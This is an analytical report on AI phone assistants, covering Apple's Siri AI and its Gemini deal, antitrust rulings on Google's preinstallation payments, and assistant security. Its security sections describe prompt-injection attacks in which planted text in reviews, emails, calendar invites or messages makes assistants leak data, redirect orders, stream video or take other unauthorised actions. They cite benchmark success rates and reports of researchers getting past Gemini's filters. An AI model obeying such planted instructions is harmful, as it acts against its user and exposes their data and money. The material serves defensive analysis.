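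Siri AI is the most visible result of this work. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Press reports added details that neither company has confirmed. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of those reports from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a price of $1 billion a year, reported by Bloomberg, and a model size of 1.2 trillion parameters. It also cites a report in The Information that Apple would fine-tune Google's models and control how users interact with them.

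People who use Siri AI are therefore not using the Gemini assistant, and the agreement doesn't give Google's assistant access to iPhones. Apple's software controls what information the model gets and what happens to its answer. Part of this software, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, uses the iPhone's search index and a component called App Toolbox, both of which work entirely on the device. If someone asks for the hotel confirmation number in an old email, the phone can search for it locally, even if a server model then helps with the answer.

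Apple released iOS 27 with the new Siri on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Siri AI is a beta feature that needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. It started in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. It is not available on iPhones in China or, because of a dispute with the European Commission, in the European Union.

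Apple is still adding to what Siri AI can do. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported an update in October. In November, Apple let developers start testing custom app actions and skills that combine several steps, but they can't submit apps with these features to the App Store until spring 2027, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. Deeper control of Apple's own apps is also not expected until spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

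Reviewers haven't been very impressed with the models. According to The Next Web, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg found the June test version slow and buggy, and roughly level with chatbots from six months earlier. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review of the finished system, also rated the models below the competition. But Viticci thought no other company could match Siri AI's advantage of being built into the phone, knowing about the user and being able to act in the apps people already use. If so, a rival assistant may need more than a better model to win over iPhone users who mainly want errands done.

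### Extensions

Siri users have been able to send questions to ChatGPT since 2024. When Apple announced the link, it said Siri would ask before sending ChatGPT a question, document or photo. Apple also said it would hide the user's internet address and that OpenAI wouldn't store the requests. If users connect a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's data policy applies instead. ChatGPT receives what the user agrees to send and can't search the phone's index.

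According to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026), the new Siri app starts with Siri but lets the user switch to ChatGPT at any time.

Extensions would open this kind of link to other companies. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (March 2026) said users would install a chatbot from the App Store and turn it on in the iPhone's Siri settings, provided its maker had added support. In test versions of iOS 27, Apple described a way to use "generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* (2026). The choice would also apply to Apple's writing and image-making tools. Siri could answer in a different voice for each company's model, so that users would know which one they were hearing.

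The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Extensions was in the test version of iOS 27 but that Apple had switched it off from its servers. The site suggested several reasons, including the dispute with the Commission and Apple's wish to present its own AI without inviting comparison. *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026) called Extensions an important missing feature. Apple released iOS 27 without announcing it, and the company's list of Apple Intelligence news has no entry for it up to 13 November. The evidence suggests that, outside test software, ChatGPT is the only third-party chatbot iPhone users can reach through Siri.

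Apple still seems to be working on it. In September MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that a person who writes as pdfu had found a mechanism in iOS 27, called Model Delegation, that would let Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT. The code is in private frameworks, the parts of iOS that Apple reserves for its own software, so other developers can't use it unless Apple opens it. The code shows that Apple has prepared for the feature, but companies often abandon features at this stage.

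Apple hasn't announced Extensions, so it hasn't explained what data Claude or Gemini would receive. The words "on demand" suggest an arrangement like the one with ChatGPT, which receives a particular request and whatever the user attaches to it. Apple could also pass on relevant details Siri finds on the phone, such as a flight time, which would make the answers more useful but send more personal data to another company.

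### Choosing the model or replacing the assistant

AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) presented the same code as a way for users to replace Siri AI, which is probably an overstatement. An extension changes which model answers a request, but Siri remains the assistant. The user still says "Hey Siri", and Apple still controls the search index, the actions in other apps and the window where the answer appears.

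This benefits users because they could get an answer from Claude without opening another app, and Claude's maker would see only the requests that Siri passed on. But the outside company can't control how users reach its assistant or how its answers appear. OpenAI reportedly complained that Siri users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that its answers appeared in cramped windows.

Android lets users replace the assistant, and iPhone users in Japan can do so for the side button. The outside company then receives the user's request directly. But neither Android nor iOS currently lets someone who prefers Claude's model use it with the access to apps that Gemini or Siri has.

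### Interpreting the dinner request

A modern language model can easily understand "Order my usual dinner and tell Anna I'll be late." An assistant whose model runs on a server is at no disadvantage with this request, because placing the order requires an internet connection anyway. ChatGPT or Claude may well understand a more complicated version better than Siri AI does.

The two assistants differ more in privacy. To work out the usual dish, Siri AI can search the phone's index locally and send what it needs to Private Cloud Compute. The independent assistant would normally send the receipts it finds to its maker's servers. On a recent Android phone, it could instead use Gemini Nano to read them. That would keep them on the phone, but it works only while the user has the assistant open.

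An iPhone user could try to combine the two by asking Siri to consult ChatGPT. This works for questions such as which wine goes with the dish. ChatGPT returns its answer as text, so Siri would still have to place the order, which it can do only if the delivery app has declared an action for ordering.

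## Preinstallation deals, defaults and competition between assistants

Siri passes questions to ChatGPT because Apple and OpenAI signed a deal in 2024, and Google pays Samsung under a contract that makes Gemini the assistant on new Galaxy phones. On Android, several of the capabilities an assistant needs to carry out an errand, including access to the wake-word chip and Computer Control, go only to assistants that the phone maker installs before sale. A company that makes an assistant but no phones therefore has to negotiate with phone makers for a place on their phones, often in competition with Google.

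A phone maker can charge to put an app's icon on new phones, make the app the default assistant, install it in the privileged folder with extra permissions, or sign it with the system's certificate. An outside company can get the icon without any of the others.

### Google's payments to Samsung

Google began paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini in January 2025, the month Samsung launched the Galaxy S25. The terms became public that April, when Peter Fitzgerald, Google's vice president for device partnerships, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. Nylen reported in *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs* that the contract runs for at least two years. Samsung gets a fixed monthly payment for each device with Gemini preinstalled, plus a percentage of what Google earns from Gemini subscriptions and advertising, although the app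 had no ads at the time.

Nobody said in open court how much Google paid Samsung to put Gemini on its phones. A Justice Department lawyer called the amount "enormous" and, according to BGR's *Google paid Samsung enormous sums to put Gemini AI on Galaxy S25*, also mentioned activation bonuses. For a rough sense of scale, Google paid $8 billion under an earlier deal, between 2020 and 2023, to make its search engine, app store and previous voice assistant the defaults on Samsung's mobile devices.

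Gemini replaced Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, as the default on the Galaxy S25, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Google controls the design of Android, so it didn't need Samsung's agreement to build features for Gemini. But Samsung chooses which assistant starts as the default on its phones, and Android lets only the default assistant use Computer Control to operate apps. If a Galaxy phone came with Bixby as the default, Gemini couldn't operate apps until the user changed the default.

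In an internal email about a possible Samsung deal, Castleberry (2024), who ran partnerships for Google's paid subscription service, argued that an offer without preinstallation would be worth little to either company. Castleberry expected preinstallation to get more people to use Gemini, some of whom would then subscribe. Castleberry added that similar offers through phone makers and mobile carriers had underperformed when the partner hadn't built the product into its own.

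Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI made Samsung competing offers, and Fitzgerald said Google took them into account in its own bid. The contract lets Samsung offer other companies' AI services too.

### Perplexity's place on Motorola phones

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and an assistant, got only limited placement on Motorola phones. According to Judge Amit Mehta's remedies ruling in the search case, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, which saved users a download. But the app would not be on the home screen, and users couldn't start it with a wake word. The deal wasn't exclusive, and Motorola also agreed to work with Microsoft's Copilot.

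ZTE's deal with ByteDance, which let Doubao press buttons in any app, shows how much more a phone maker can give.

### Apple's deals with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's deal with Apple put ChatGPT inside Siri, where it receives only what the user agrees to send and cannot control the iPhone. OpenAI had expected the deal to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions, according to The Next Web, and by June 2026 its lawyers were considering a notice accusing Apple of breach of contract.

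Under a 2026 agreement, Google supplies technology for Apple's models, but the agreement gives the Gemini assistant no access to the iPhone. The two companies were apparently discussing AI by March 2024, three months before Apple announced its link with ChatGPT. That month, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, forwarded an email headed "Apple Google AI Terms". The U.S. Department of Justice lists the email among its exhibits from the search case.

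Scott Morton warns against reading much into the $1 billion a year that Apple reportedly pays Google for its AI models, because Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in search revenue. If Google raised its search payment by $1.5 billion, it would in effect be paying Apple $500 million to use Google's models. An outsider who sees only the AI fee can't tell whether Apple is buying a model or Google is buying a position on the iPhone.

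Scott Morton wants the European Commission to investigate the agreement separately, because it could close the iPhone to other AI companies just as Google favors Gemini on Android. There is little public evidence that it would. Siri still offers ChatGPT, and Apple has built an unreleased feature, Extensions, to let in other chatbots.

### What the US search case changed

In August 2024 Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying for exclusive defaults. Google paid Apple about 36% of the resulting search revenue, and required makers of certified Android phones to preinstall Google Search on the home screen. Fitzgerald testified that, until April 2025, Google's search agreement had also required Samsung to preinstall only Google's search engine and assistant, a rule that evidently didn't cover Samsung's own Bixby. According to PYMNTS, a government lawyer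 pointed out that Google had sent phone makers its amended agreements only days before the hearing began.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) collects testimony from Google's rivals. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, called distribution "existential" because people may think the product they find on their device is the only one available. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity said a ban on exclusive contracts wouldn't be enough, since Google's partners would still fear losing revenue.

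Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on 5 December. The case was about search, but Mehta applied the rules to Gemini because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines. He wanted to stop Google from repeating its search strategy with AI. Google asked for looser rules for Gemini, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains, and lost on each of these points:

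| | Google's proposal | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Can Google withhold its other apps from a phone maker that refuses Gemini? | Yes for apps such as Maps and YouTube, no for Search, Chrome and the Play Store | No, for any Google app |
| Does the ban apply if no contract states the condition? | No | Yes |
| How long can a deal to place Gemini last? | Several years, if the partner can leave each year | One year |

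Google argued that it had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft made similar demands when it distributed Copilot. Mehta saw no evidence for the claim about Microsoft, and said that the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google on equal terms with its rivals. On the length of deals, the government had warned that Google could discourage partners from leaving by raising its payments every year.

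Google can't pay a phone maker to keep rival assistants off its phones, or make payment for Gemini on one phone depend on its placement on another. A manufacturer could therefore sell one phone model with Gemini as the default and another with ChatGPT. A deal that makes Gemini a default in Siri must expire after a year and leave Apple free to promote competitors. It is less clear whether these limits apply to an AI model that Google supplies for Apple's own assistant.

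The court's rules apply to devices sold in the United States and run for six years from early February 2026. Google's contract with Samsung, which had a two-year minimum, couldn't continue unchanged in the United States. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* reported that the 2024 ruling was under appeal and that a separate appeal over the remedies had just been filed, so higher courts could still change the rules.

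The remedies also require Google to share some search data and results with qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies. Access to these would help a rival assistant answer questions but not send a message or order food.

Mehta didn't ban payments, because he expected a ban to seriously harm phone makers, browser companies and consumers. He also rejected a rule that would have stopped Google from using Android to favor its own products, finding no legal or factual basis for it. The government had listed Circle to Search and on-device AI among the areas the rule would cover. A US phone maker can therefore preload ChatGPT beside Gemini without losing the Play Store, but Google can keep the long press and the AppFunctions list closed to ChatGPT.

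### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025, two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), they alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by building ChatGPT into Apple's devices. The defendants replied that their arrangement had never been exclusive.

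On 14 September 2026 the Musk companies asked the judge to dismiss their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The settlement is confidential, so it isn't public whether Grok will get a place in Siri. OpenAI can't see the terms either, because the court ruled that they weren't relevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

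With Apple out of the case, the court is less likely to rule on whether a phone maker may build one company's chatbot into its operating system and leave out the rest.

### How strongly defaults hold

The best figures on the effect of defaults come from search. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who testified for the government, estimated that rivals could gain up to 38 percentage points of US searches if the court banned Google's payments for defaults. That would cut Google's share from 89%, its level in 2020, to 51%. Searches on Apple devices made up 18 of the 38 points, and searches on Android made up 13.

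This is one side's estimate of a potential shift, not a measurement of what users did after a default changed. Still, testimony from Google's own expert, the economist Kevin Murphy, supports part of the argument. He said that if Google could pay its partners without requiring promotion in return, they would likely make Google the default anyway. If so, the final judgment may change less than its prohibitions suggest, because Google can still pay its partners.

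Chatbots had a very different history from search engines. Millions of people sought out ChatGPT although most phones didn't come with it. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. By Google's count, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and Gemini about 140 million. These figures show that a popular product can overcome a missing default, but they are weak evidence of how well Google's payments to Samsung for Gemini worked. OpenAI's estimate predates those payments, and Google's count came only about three months after they began.

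Preinstallation and default status may matter more for assistants that carry out tasks than for chatbots. A chatbot needs little more than an internet connection, so ChatGPT worked almost as well as a downloaded app as it would have if Samsung had preinstalled it. An assistant that orders dinner needs access to the phone that downloading the app doesn't provide. Someone who changes search engines also gives up little besides a habit, while someone who replaces Gemini on a recent Galaxy phone loses screen automation. Users are probably less likely to leave a default if they would lose a feature.

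Phone owners may be more willing to switch to ChatGPT than they were to small, unfamiliar search engines, because many of them know ChatGPT at least as well as Gemini. Antonio Rangel, a Caltech neuroscientist who testified for the government, said that defaults hold better when people know the default brand and have used it for a long time.

### The economic case for integration

A company that makes both the operating system and the assistant can design them together. It can load one shared model instead of several copies, test the assistant against each new version of the system, and fix a fault without waiting for another company. Viticci's review of iOS 27 identified this close integration as Siri AI's advantage over rivals with better models.

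Users also know whom to hold responsible when one company makes both the assistant and the operating system, as Apple does with Siri and the iPhone. The argument is weaker on a Galaxy phone, where Samsung and Google share the work of making them. It is weaker still for purchases, because Google states on its help page that the user is responsible if Gemini buys something by mistake.

The more serious argument for letting Google reserve features for its own assistant concerns investment. Google paid to develop Computer Control, and part of its reward is an assistant that can do things rivals can't. If Google had to share every such feature free of charge, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires, it would have less reason to build the next one, though it would still have some because Gemini needs the features too and better features help sell Android phones.

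Google's payments can also help people who never use Gemini, because phone makers can spend the money on better hardware or lower prices. Mehta found that cutting off the payments would cause substantial, in some cases crippling, harm to Google's partners.

### The economic case for openness

Scott Morton starts from the fact that most people carry one phone. A user can open several websites on a computer, but an assistant can't carry out tasks for them unless it works on their phone. If Google or Apple withholds access to the microphone chip or the ability to act in other apps, people will prefer the built-in assistant even when a rival has a better model.

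An early lead could then grow, because more users give an assistant's maker more interactions to learn from, which improves the product and attracts more users. Scott Morton argues that Google's search monopoly grew this way and that courts took more than a decade to respond, so regulators should act before one assistant dominates the market. Openness might also attract investment, because a start-up could raise money knowing that phone makers had to give its assistant access.

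The parallel with search isn't exact. Mehta described the AI chatbot market as highly competitive, with many new entrants and plenty of capital, and Google was well behind ChatGPT in early 2025. Scott Morton accepts that competition is strong but worries that it could disappear quickly. ChatGPT's success is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that an ordinary app is unlikely to succeed, though the prediction could still prove right if people start choosing assistants mainly for the tasks they can carry out.

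Openness also has drawbacks for users, and Scott Morton describes one. Some assistants need a powerful phone to process data locally, while others do most of their processing on servers. A local assistant will work poorly on a cheap phone, and a cloud assistant won't make full use of an expensive phone's hardware. Users would have to learn which assistants suit their phones, but a phone maker can spare them this by choosing a suitable one.

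Auctions for the default don't reliably select the better assistant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival expects to earn $6 from each phone where its assistant is the default. Google expects to earn the same from Gemini, but also expects to lose $5 in search advertising on each phone where the rival takes over. The rival can offer at most $6 and Google up to $11, so Google can win even with a somewhat worse assistant.

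Some of Google's staff did expect such losses. Nylen quotes a 2024 internal memo that called a loss of search traffic and advertising "inevitable", although Sissie Hsiao, who ran Gemini, told the court that it hadn't happened and might not.

### Mixed incentives

Phone makers gain from competition between assistants even when they sell the default to Google. Samsung could use the offers from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI to get a better price, but only while those companies remain credible bidders. Motorola's arrangements with Perplexity and Microsoft may also reduce its dependence on Google. But a manufacturer that gives up Google's payments to promote a smaller partner loses revenue that its competitors keep, which is the fear Shevelenko described.

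Apple also earns money from rival assistants. It takes a share of subscriptions bought through the App Store, so it benefits when an iPhone owner pays for Claude there, even if that person rarely uses Siri. MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reported that Extensions could increase these subscriptions. But the new Siri is one of the main reasons Apple offers people to buy a recent iPhone, and giving Claude the same access would weaken that reason.

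Apple receives a share of Google's search revenue, so it has a reason to earn money from chatbots before they replace more searches. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were turning to chatbots. He also accepted that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

OpenAI complained about distribution in the case against Google, but it defends its arrangement with Apple in the case that Musk's companies brought. It has also sought its own means of distribution. Turley testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it, which the court didn't do.

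OpenAI is also developing its own hardware, which could reach users without a place on another company's phone. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, alleging that it had used stolen trade secrets to speed up that work (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

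## Security risks of deep access and whether first-party status reduces them

An assistant with deep access, whether it comes from a deal with a phone maker or from Google itself, is a useful target for attackers. They can plant text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email or a web page, and the assistant may treat that text as an instruction from its user. This attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, doesn't require breaking into the phone or persuading the user to install anything.

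During the dinner errand, the assistant might read a stranger's review of the user's favorite restaurant while looking for the usual dish. If the review contains planted instructions and the assistant follows them, the food might go to another address, or the stranger might receive Anna's phone number.

The sandbox doesn't prevent this. Android checks which app is trying to open the contacts list, and the request does come from the assistant, which has the user's permission. The stranger has no app on the phone for Android to block. Permissions control which apps may act. That is enough for most apps, because a calendar app doesn't follow instructions written in an appointment, but a language model might. According to *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of assistants that read the screen through Android's accessibility features, prompt injection exploits the lack of a strict separation between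 trusted instructions and untrusted text.

### How often planted instructions work

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps on simulated phones. Each task began with a harmless request from the user. The researchers planted a harmful instruction in something the model would come across during the task, such as a text message, a web page, a social media post, a stored file or the output of an outside tool. They counted an attack as successful if the model carried out all or part of the instruction, for example by emailing private information to the attacker. They excluded tasks in which the model got stuck before it reached the planted text, because those tasks didn't show whether it would have resisted.

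| Model | Tasks counted, out of 142 | Attack succeeded | Model resisted and finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two models, which specialize in operating screens, look safest, but they also got stuck most often. Chen and colleagues suspect that weaker ability partly explains these models' lower rates of following planted instructions. Gemini 3 Pro got stuck least often and followed planted instructions most often.

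In a further experiment, the researchers told Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro that was not among the six, to treat content in apps as untrusted. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 51.6% to 37.0% on Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% on Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the improvement came from the models giving up. With the warning, the number of times a model resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's task rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash. An unfinished task is much better than stolen data, but people would soon stop using an assistant that often abandons its work.

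For every model, planted instructions were least effective in the output of outside tools. This is a point in favor of AppFunctions, which also returns structured results to the assistant, over operating an app through its screen. The comparison is indirect, though, because the test used MCP tools, not functions declared by Android apps.

These figures come from tests of models without the confirmation steps or app restrictions that Google builds into the Gemini assistant, and Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025. On the other hand, the tests didn't include notifications or pop-up windows, which attackers could also use. The results show how much an assistant's security depends on the safeguards around its model.

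### Attacks on Gemini itself

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested attacks on the real Gemini web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and the instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about any of these.

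The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or leaked the contents of emails. In others, it opened the windows in the user's home, turned on the boiler, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The Zoom attack matters most for phones because Gemini opened another app to do something it couldn't do alone.

Nassi and colleagues rated each threat by combining its possible harm with its likelihood, which depended on factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. They rated 73% of the threats high to critical. These ratings are judgments about risk and can't be compared with the success rates above, because the researchers didn't report how often each attack would work across many users.

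On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks. Google said on 26 June that it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that detects planted instructions. The researchers reassessed the risks with protections in place and concluded that they could fall to between very low and medium.

Those protections don't seem to have solved the problem. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes two studies in which researchers got past several layers of Gemini's filters. One used calendar invitations, and the other could use a message from any messaging app, including an ordinary text message, so a stranger would need only the user's phone number. In both studies, Gemini took actions its user hadn't authorized.

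### Testing the claim that outside assistants are more dangerous

Google and Apple both argue that assistants from other companies would put users at greater risk. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, write that outside companies "do not have the same incentives" to protect people's phones. They want Google and phone makers to keep the power to approve, suspend and remove assistants. Apple makes the same argument about incentives and adds that, under the Commission's draft, Google could not have cut off a company it knew was misusing Google's on-device models.

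Deep access creates two kinds of risk. One comes from the access itself, which an attacker can exploit through any assistant that has it. The other depends on the company behind the assistant, including whether anyone has checked it, how fast it fixes faults, what it does with data and who is liable when something goes wrong.

First-party status gives no visible protection against prompt injection. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite prompt injection as a reason to keep unvetted assistants out, but Nassi and colleagues demonstrated it on Google's own assistant. Apple's warning that planted instructions can hijack AI systems applies equally to Siri AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also did worse on the benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that doesn't prove Anthropic would make a safer phone assistant.

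An assistant's access seems to matter more to security than who makes it. Nassi and colleagues note that Gemini may have more tools on Android than on the iPhone, where it is an ordinary third-party app. Google makes both versions, but an attacker who took over Gemini on an iPhone could probably do less. A third-party assistant with Gemini's Android access would expose its users to the same kinds of attack.

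Malicious assistants are a real danger, and vetting apps is the strongest part of Google's case. A criminal could publish an assistant designed to steal, with no need for prompt injection. Malicious apps have already abused accessibility services in this way. Kleidermacher and Liderman worry most about unvetted apps getting continuous, hidden access to the microphone and screen, and that worry seems justified.

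They cite an estimate that people around the world lost $442 billion to scams in one year, and a survey in which 44% of respondents encountered a mobile scam every day. Fraud is clearly common, but neither figure shows whether assistants cause it or whether an outside assistant is riskier than Gemini. Twelve outside experts signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA and TrustCB, and these companies could gain from stricter checks. The Open Markets Institute calls Google's security arguments overstated, but it also has a side in the dispute because it campaigns against monopolies.

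Google took about four months to report that it had strengthened Gemini's defenses, while an unknown developer might never have responded. But OpenAI and Anthropic also run their models on servers and can change them without waiting for users to update an app, so repairs are a stronger reason to prefer large, established companies over unknown ones than to prefer Google over its rivals.

Google has a modest advantage in data handling. Someone who uses Gmail has already trusted Google with their email, and connecting ChatGPT to it gives a second company access. This adds exposure even if OpenAI protects the data well. A first-party assistant adds less exposure, at least for people who already use the platform maker's other services.

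Google's Kleidermacher and Liderman say that the company and phone makers have "direct accountability to protect users". This claim is harder to accept because Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes.

Phone makers' checks also vary. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* describes phone makers as having a key role in vetting assistants that use Android's capabilities. ZTE, however, had a commercial reason to grant broad access, and it let Doubao press any button in any app.

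The evidence supports checking an assistant's maker before granting deep access, and being able to withdraw that access later. It doesn't show that first-party assistants are safe from hijacking. It also doesn't justify reserving deep access for the platform maker's own product, since outside makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to distinguish from scammers. The Commission's order allows checks on outside assistants for some features, though Google considers those checks too easy to bypass.

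### What Google's safeguards can and cannot stop

Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, from May 2026, describes how the company protects people who let Gemini act for them. Most of the measures limit the damage a planted instruction can do rather than prevent Gemini from following it.

Gemini can work only in apps that the user has allowed, and it starts a task only when the user asks, so instructions planted in a restaurant review can't make it open a banking app outside the task. An attacker could still change an address or a message inside an allowed app. Apps that are harmless separately can also be risky together. For example, a user might allow a shopping app, which contains strangers' reviews, and an email app, which can send information to anyone. Android asks about each app individually, so the user may never consider the combination.

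If an assistant asks for confirmation before paying, a user who reads the order can catch a wrong dish or address. Google says it designed Gemini to require confirmation before purchases, but on its help page it says only that Gemini "may" pause at that point, and it lists an order placed without confirmation as a possible result of prompt injection. This safeguard works only if Gemini's own software recognizes that a payment is coming. A bank's fingerprint check gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on Gemini.

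Assistants can also leak sensitive information. In tests by Chen and colleagues, most of the models readily gave it away, while financial harm was notably high only for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini is meant to ask before it sends a message, which would stop some leaks, but only if the user noticed the sensitive information in the message.

Computer Control's hidden screen keeps an assistant away from the user's other apps and from Android's permission dialogs, but it can't filter what an app displays. A delivery app, for example, shows the same restaurant reviews there as on the real screen, and the assistant reads them the same way.

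The user can watch Gemini work, and a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google calls monitoring the most important way to protect against the risks, but someone who delegated a task in order to do something else, such as cook, may not be watching. Google also warns that planted text can be hidden from people but visible to the assistant. A careful user could still notice its effects, such as an unfamiliar delivery address.

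Google planned to have Android's Privacy Dashboard show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. If Gemini opened an email app during a dinner order, the dashboard would show it, which should make the user suspicious. The dashboard would be much less useful if Gemini had a reason to open the app, because the planned record doesn't cover what the assistant did there. It also wouldn't help someone who noticed a strange payment on a monthly bank statement weeks later, because it covers only the last 24 hours.

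A user can withdraw an assistant's permission, and Google can drop an app or an assistant from its lists without waiting for a new version of Android. Either step stops further harm but can't unsend an email. Changes to the assistant may also remain. Some of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues altered Gemini's long-term memory, which persists between conversations, so the user would have to clear that as well.

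Detection is the only one of Google's measures aimed at the planted text itself. In June 2025, Google described training Gemini to resist such instructions and running separate models to spot them, with the realistic aim of making attacks harder and more expensive. Almost a year later, *Android's Agentic Future* said Google was still building new protections against prompt injection for tasks in which Gemini acts on the phone. On the help page, Google advises users not to give Gemini tasks that involve sensitive information and says its safeguards can't guarantee protection against every risk.

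Android itself enforces some of these limits, such as the list of apps for each session, so they would work equally well for an outside assistant using Computer Control. Gemini's confirmations and filters are part of Gemini, so every other company would have to build its own. Some would do it badly, which is another reason to check assistants before granting access.

### Whether people read consent dialogs

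Several of these safeguards depend on a person reading a dialog and making a sensible decision. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012), a study of earlier Android dialogs, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

That was before Android 6 introduced runtime permissions, which let people see what a request was for. In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys*, Bonné and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of runtime requests. They may have read the requests and had good reason to accept, as when someone taps a photo app's shutter button and is asked for camera access. But with so many requests accepted, a dialog alone will stop few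 apps.

Dialogs about assistants are harder to judge than dialogs about a camera because the user has to imagine what an assistant might do with a whole app, including what might go wrong if it reads something hostile. The consequences also change as the user allows more apps. Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, one of the experts quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman, expects "consent fatigue" to become much worse when an assistant carries out tasks with many steps. Users will probably start tapping "Allow" without reading if the assistant asks about every step, but if it asks only once at the start, they approve actions they can't foresee.

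Apple argues that the Commission has no basis for assuming that users can understand and manage permissions from several apps that affect one another. This is a good point, but it applies to first-party assistants too. Gemini's screen automation also asks the user for permission and offers "Always allow", and people have no obvious reason to read Google's dialog more carefully than OpenAI's. They may read it less carefully if they trust Google.

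Consent works better with limits that still apply when the user approves a request by mistake. Apple describes limits that an operating system can impose, such as controlling which content reaches each app and excluding sensitive screens from captures. A platform maker could apply these to every assistant, including its own. Apple has suggested routing third-party assistants' requests through a trusted assistant built into the system, which would keep Apple in charge of the limits.

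### Signal's objection to assistants of every kind

Signal, a nonprofit messaging app, objects to giving assistants deep access, whoever makes them. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them, but an assistant that captures the screen gets the text after Signal has decrypted it. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, concluded that assistants with near-total access to a person's digital life are incompatible with this kind of encryption.

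In 2025 Signal stopped Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots, from capturing its messages by default. Signal extended the approach to phones on 20 November 2026. Whittaker (2026) announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would prevent screenshots on iOS 27 and would block screen capture on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off in Signal's settings.

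Whittaker admits that the block is incomplete, because an assistant might still find Signal data in files stored on the device. Because clear documentation was lacking, Signal had to spend months investigating how Google's and Apple's assistants read apps. Whittaker asks the system makers for better documentation and a simple way for developers to block assistants from their apps without making the apps worse for users. Currently, Signal users on iOS 27 have to give up ordinary screenshots to keep Siri AI from reading their chats.

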